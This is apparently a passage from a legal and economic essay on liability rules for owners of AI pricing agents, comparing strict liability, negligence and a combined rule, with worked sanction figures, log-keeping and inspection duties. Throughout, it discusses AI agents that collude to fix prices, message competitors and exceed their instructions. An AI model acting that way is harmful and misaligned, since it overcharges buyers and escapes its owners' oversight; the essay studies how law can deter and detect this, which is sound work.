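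An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, so a believable threat of punishment matters much less. According to Idowu and colleagues, sanctions on AI systems must change their objectives, their access or the conditions of their deployment. But the owner's managers still decide whether to look for collusion, and they have the motive to stay ignorant that Arlen described.

Where belief is not a problem, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a simpler rule that adjusts the sanction to the chance of detection. The hypothetical owner would pay $30 million if it had a 10% chance of being caught and $6 million if monitoring had raised that chance to 50%. Either way, each episode of collusion would cost it $3 million on average, so monitoring would no longer increase its expected penalty. A court would have to estimate the chance of detection, but not judge the quality of the monitoring. Because the owner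 also gains $3 million from each episode, both sanctions would need to more than double before the owner would pay for monitoring. The rule also gives an owner no reason to report a cartel it has already found, so the rule would need a separate discount for reporting.

#### Passing the penalty on to the software

An owner that fears liability can make its AI agent's goal account for that risk. Garra's experiment did something similar with a deduction from profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. The deduction depended on the chance of detection and on how much each seller had overcharged so far. Nobody told the agents about the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed it.

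The experiment used one model and seven runs for each condition, and its penalty relied on knowing the competitive price. Still, it suggests that a penalty can affect software that does not understand the penalty. The design came from an economic model of cartels in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not. That is a reason to tie what owners pay to how much buyers overpaid.

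Owners can also prevent collusion without making it easier to detect, for example by blocking messages to competitors or choosing a different model. Strict liability encourages such measures, provided the expected sanction exceeds the gain from collusion. With a 10% chance of detection and a $3 million gain, the sanction must be above $30 million. A legislator could therefore leave these choices to owners and impose specific duties only for keeping logs, reading them and reporting what they contain.

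#### Logs that an owner can delete

Software records make a monitoring duty easier to enforce. Arlen and Kraakman worried that courts would struggle to assess human effort, but thought courts could check a library of recorded calls. An AI agent's message log is similar, and its owner can also record when a reviewer opened each message.

The combined rule could fail if the owner does not keep the log. If deleting it lowered the chance of detection from 10% to 2%, an owner that looked away would expect to pay only $0.16 million a year, even with the $40 million sanction, while earning $0.6 million from collusion.

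Yao argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court could therefore presume that missing messages would have hurt the owner's case. *Delegation Rights* (2026) goes further and would hold providers of AI agents responsible for failing to keep required logs. But a presumption helps only if someone brings a case, and deleting messages makes that less likely.

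Arlen and Kraakman mention a better remedy, which is to inspect monitoring programmes without waiting for a violation. An inspector could ask for last month's messages and the record of who reviewed them. If inspectors visited one owner in twenty each year, the penalty for having no logs would need to be about $11 million to make the invented owner monitor. If they visited half of all owners, about $1.1 million would be enough. Frequent inspections are more practical for software than for sales meetings because an owner can send its logs electronically.

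#### One model with many owners

Many owners may rent the same model, and its faults can appear in all their markets at once. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) analyses correlated algorithms as a possible mechanism for tacit collusion. Once the authorities expose one cartel, they know to investigate other owners who rent the same model. If that raised the chance of detection when an owner doesn't monitor to about a third, the hypothetical owner would monitor even under a flat $20 million sanction, as long as it gained nothing from collusion.

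Sharing a model also weakens each owner's reason to test it, because the owner who pays for a test shares the benefit with all the others. That strengthens the case for requiring suppliers to test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* doubts that competition among suppliers would be enough, because their customers want profits and may prefer the model that reaches high prices fastest.

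### Owners who cannot pay

All these incentives depend on the owner being able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a party with $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 as liability for $30,000. Such a party may therefore take too little care, or engage in a risky activity that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

With sanctions of $2 million and $40 million and a $3 million gain, the hypothetical owner monitors only if it has more than $35 million in assets. Otherwise, bankruptcy limits its loss so much that not monitoring is cheaper. A smaller firm would usually gain less from a cartel, but its monitoring costs might not fall in proportion. If a vendor could monitor for many clients and charge each $50,000 a year, the threshold would fall to $22.5 million.

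Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful firm avoids liability, so even one with limited assets has a strong reason to take care. If the hypothetical owner paid nothing when it monitored, the threshold would fall from $35 million to $30 million.

Compulsory insurance could also protect buyers, but its effect on oversight depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell finds that a client takes appropriate care if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured client may take none. Reading message logs should help insurers observe care. Like indemnities, insurance is better suited to covering damages than fines.

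A legislator could instead require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude some firms that could afford the average harm they cause but not the worst case. Shavell (2005) modeled asset and insurance requirements for individuals and expected many of the conclusions to apply to firms. Another option is to make a richer party liable as well, provided it can control the risk. A vendor that runs pricing agents for hundreds of small shops is a much better candidate than a developer that never sees the agents' messages.

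### Comparing the rules

| What the owner decides | Strict liability | Negligence | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep logs | It may keep few, since they expose it | It keeps those that prove its care | It keeps them if their absence triggers the high sanction |
| Whether to look | It may prefer not to | It looks if courts expect it to | It looks if the gap between the sanctions is large enough |
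| Whether to outsource pricing | It remains liable | It may claim that it reasonably relied on the vendor | It remains liable and needs the vendor's logs to qualify for the low sanction |
| How many AI agents to run | It counts the expected harm from each, if it can pay | It may run too many, since careful owners pay nothing | It counts the harm if the low sanction is high enough |
| What to do if it is small | It has less to lose than the sanction | It has a stronger reason to take care | It has less to lose, but shared monitoring helps |

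#### Objections to strict liability

Critics of strict liability most often complain that it would discourage useful automation. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that people who bear full liability for AI agents will control them tightly and limit what they can achieve. It recommends starting with full liability and moving gradually to insurance and collateral that the agents post.

Little is lost if tight control stops an AI agent from emailing competitors about prices, and having to return an overcharge does not make honest automation unprofitable. But penalties above the overcharge could deter an owner that cannot prevent every violation from using an AI agent at all. Under the combined rule with sanctions of $6 million and $60 million, the hypothetical owner loses $0.3 million a year even if it monitors, so it would abandon an agent that saved it less than that. Society might also lose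 benefits that don't appear in the owner's accounts, such as a reduction in food waste from a pricing agent. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, identifies benefits to others as one of the few features of AI that may justify adjusting liability law.

This is a reason to keep the sanction for careful owners moderate, but a poor reason to excuse them altogether, because buyers would then pay for the experiment. Arlen's objection to strict liability is more serious, because an owner that stays ignorant also gives up the chance to stop a cartel early.

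#### Objections to negligence

A negligence rule would reward A for reading its logs and punish B for never opening its own. Software cannot owe anyone a duty of care, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would place the duty on others, such as the deployer. Europe has no common rule for this because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

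One difficulty is that users cannot always foresee what an autonomous system will decide. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises this problem but expects negligence to become more useful as the dangers become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers ought to know such harm can happen, because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published. Given the published tests of pricing agents, deployers also ought to know that agents can fix prices.

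A bigger danger is the sham programme that Wils feared, because under negligence it could free a firm from liability and not just reduce its penalty. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, explains the history of corporate criminal law by how companies and their agents shift risk to one another. A company can blame software more easily than it can blame an employee.

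A measurable standard would be harder to fake. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a test that an auditor could apply to a seller's pricing data. The test measures calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. A seller that keeps passing up profitable price cuts looks less like a competitor. Other tests involve forcing a price cut and watching for retaliation, but *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that these can miss programs that charge high prices without retaliating against price cuts. Courts would still need the messages to tell B from C.

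Even a perfect standard of care would let careful owners keep money they should not. Suppose a firm runs AI agents in 20 markets, monitors them all, and still faces a 10% yearly chance of collusion in each. It can expect two cartels a year and $6 million in total overcharges. Under negligence it owes nothing, so it has no reason to consider whether it is using agents in too many markets. If careful firms faced the $6 million sanction for each detected cartel, and half of cartels were detected, the firm would expect to pay $6 million a year, exactly what buyers lost. A legislator who preferred negligence could fix part of this problem by making every owner repay the overcharge and requiring proof of carelessness only for penalties beyond that.

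#### Objections to the combined rule

The combined rule is the most demanding for courts, because they must estimate the harm and the chance of detection and then decide whether the owner monitored well enough. Arlen and Kraakman reply that a judge need only decide whether some additional measure would have been worth its cost, not work out the ideal monitoring programme. That decision is manageable when the owner never opened its logs, but much harder when the owner read a tenth of its AI agent's messages and the lawyers disagree about whether it should have read a fifth.

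A court's mistakes in judging monitoring are also expensive when the sanctions are $6 million and $60 million. An owner that expects the court to find fault however well it monitors may decide not to monitor. A cautious owner may spend far more on extra oversight than it is worth, or give up a useful AI agent. The $60 million sanction will also often exceed a small firm's assets, which brings back Shavell's problem.

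Arlen and Kraakman would reduce the risk of error with intermediate sanctions, which lower a firm's penalty for each duty it fulfils. This suits A's case better than an all-or-nothing penalty. If A reports the emails, it has met one duty, but a court may find that ten months was too long to leave them unread. A would then pay more than a firm that had caught the deal in its first month, but less than B, which neither looked nor reported.
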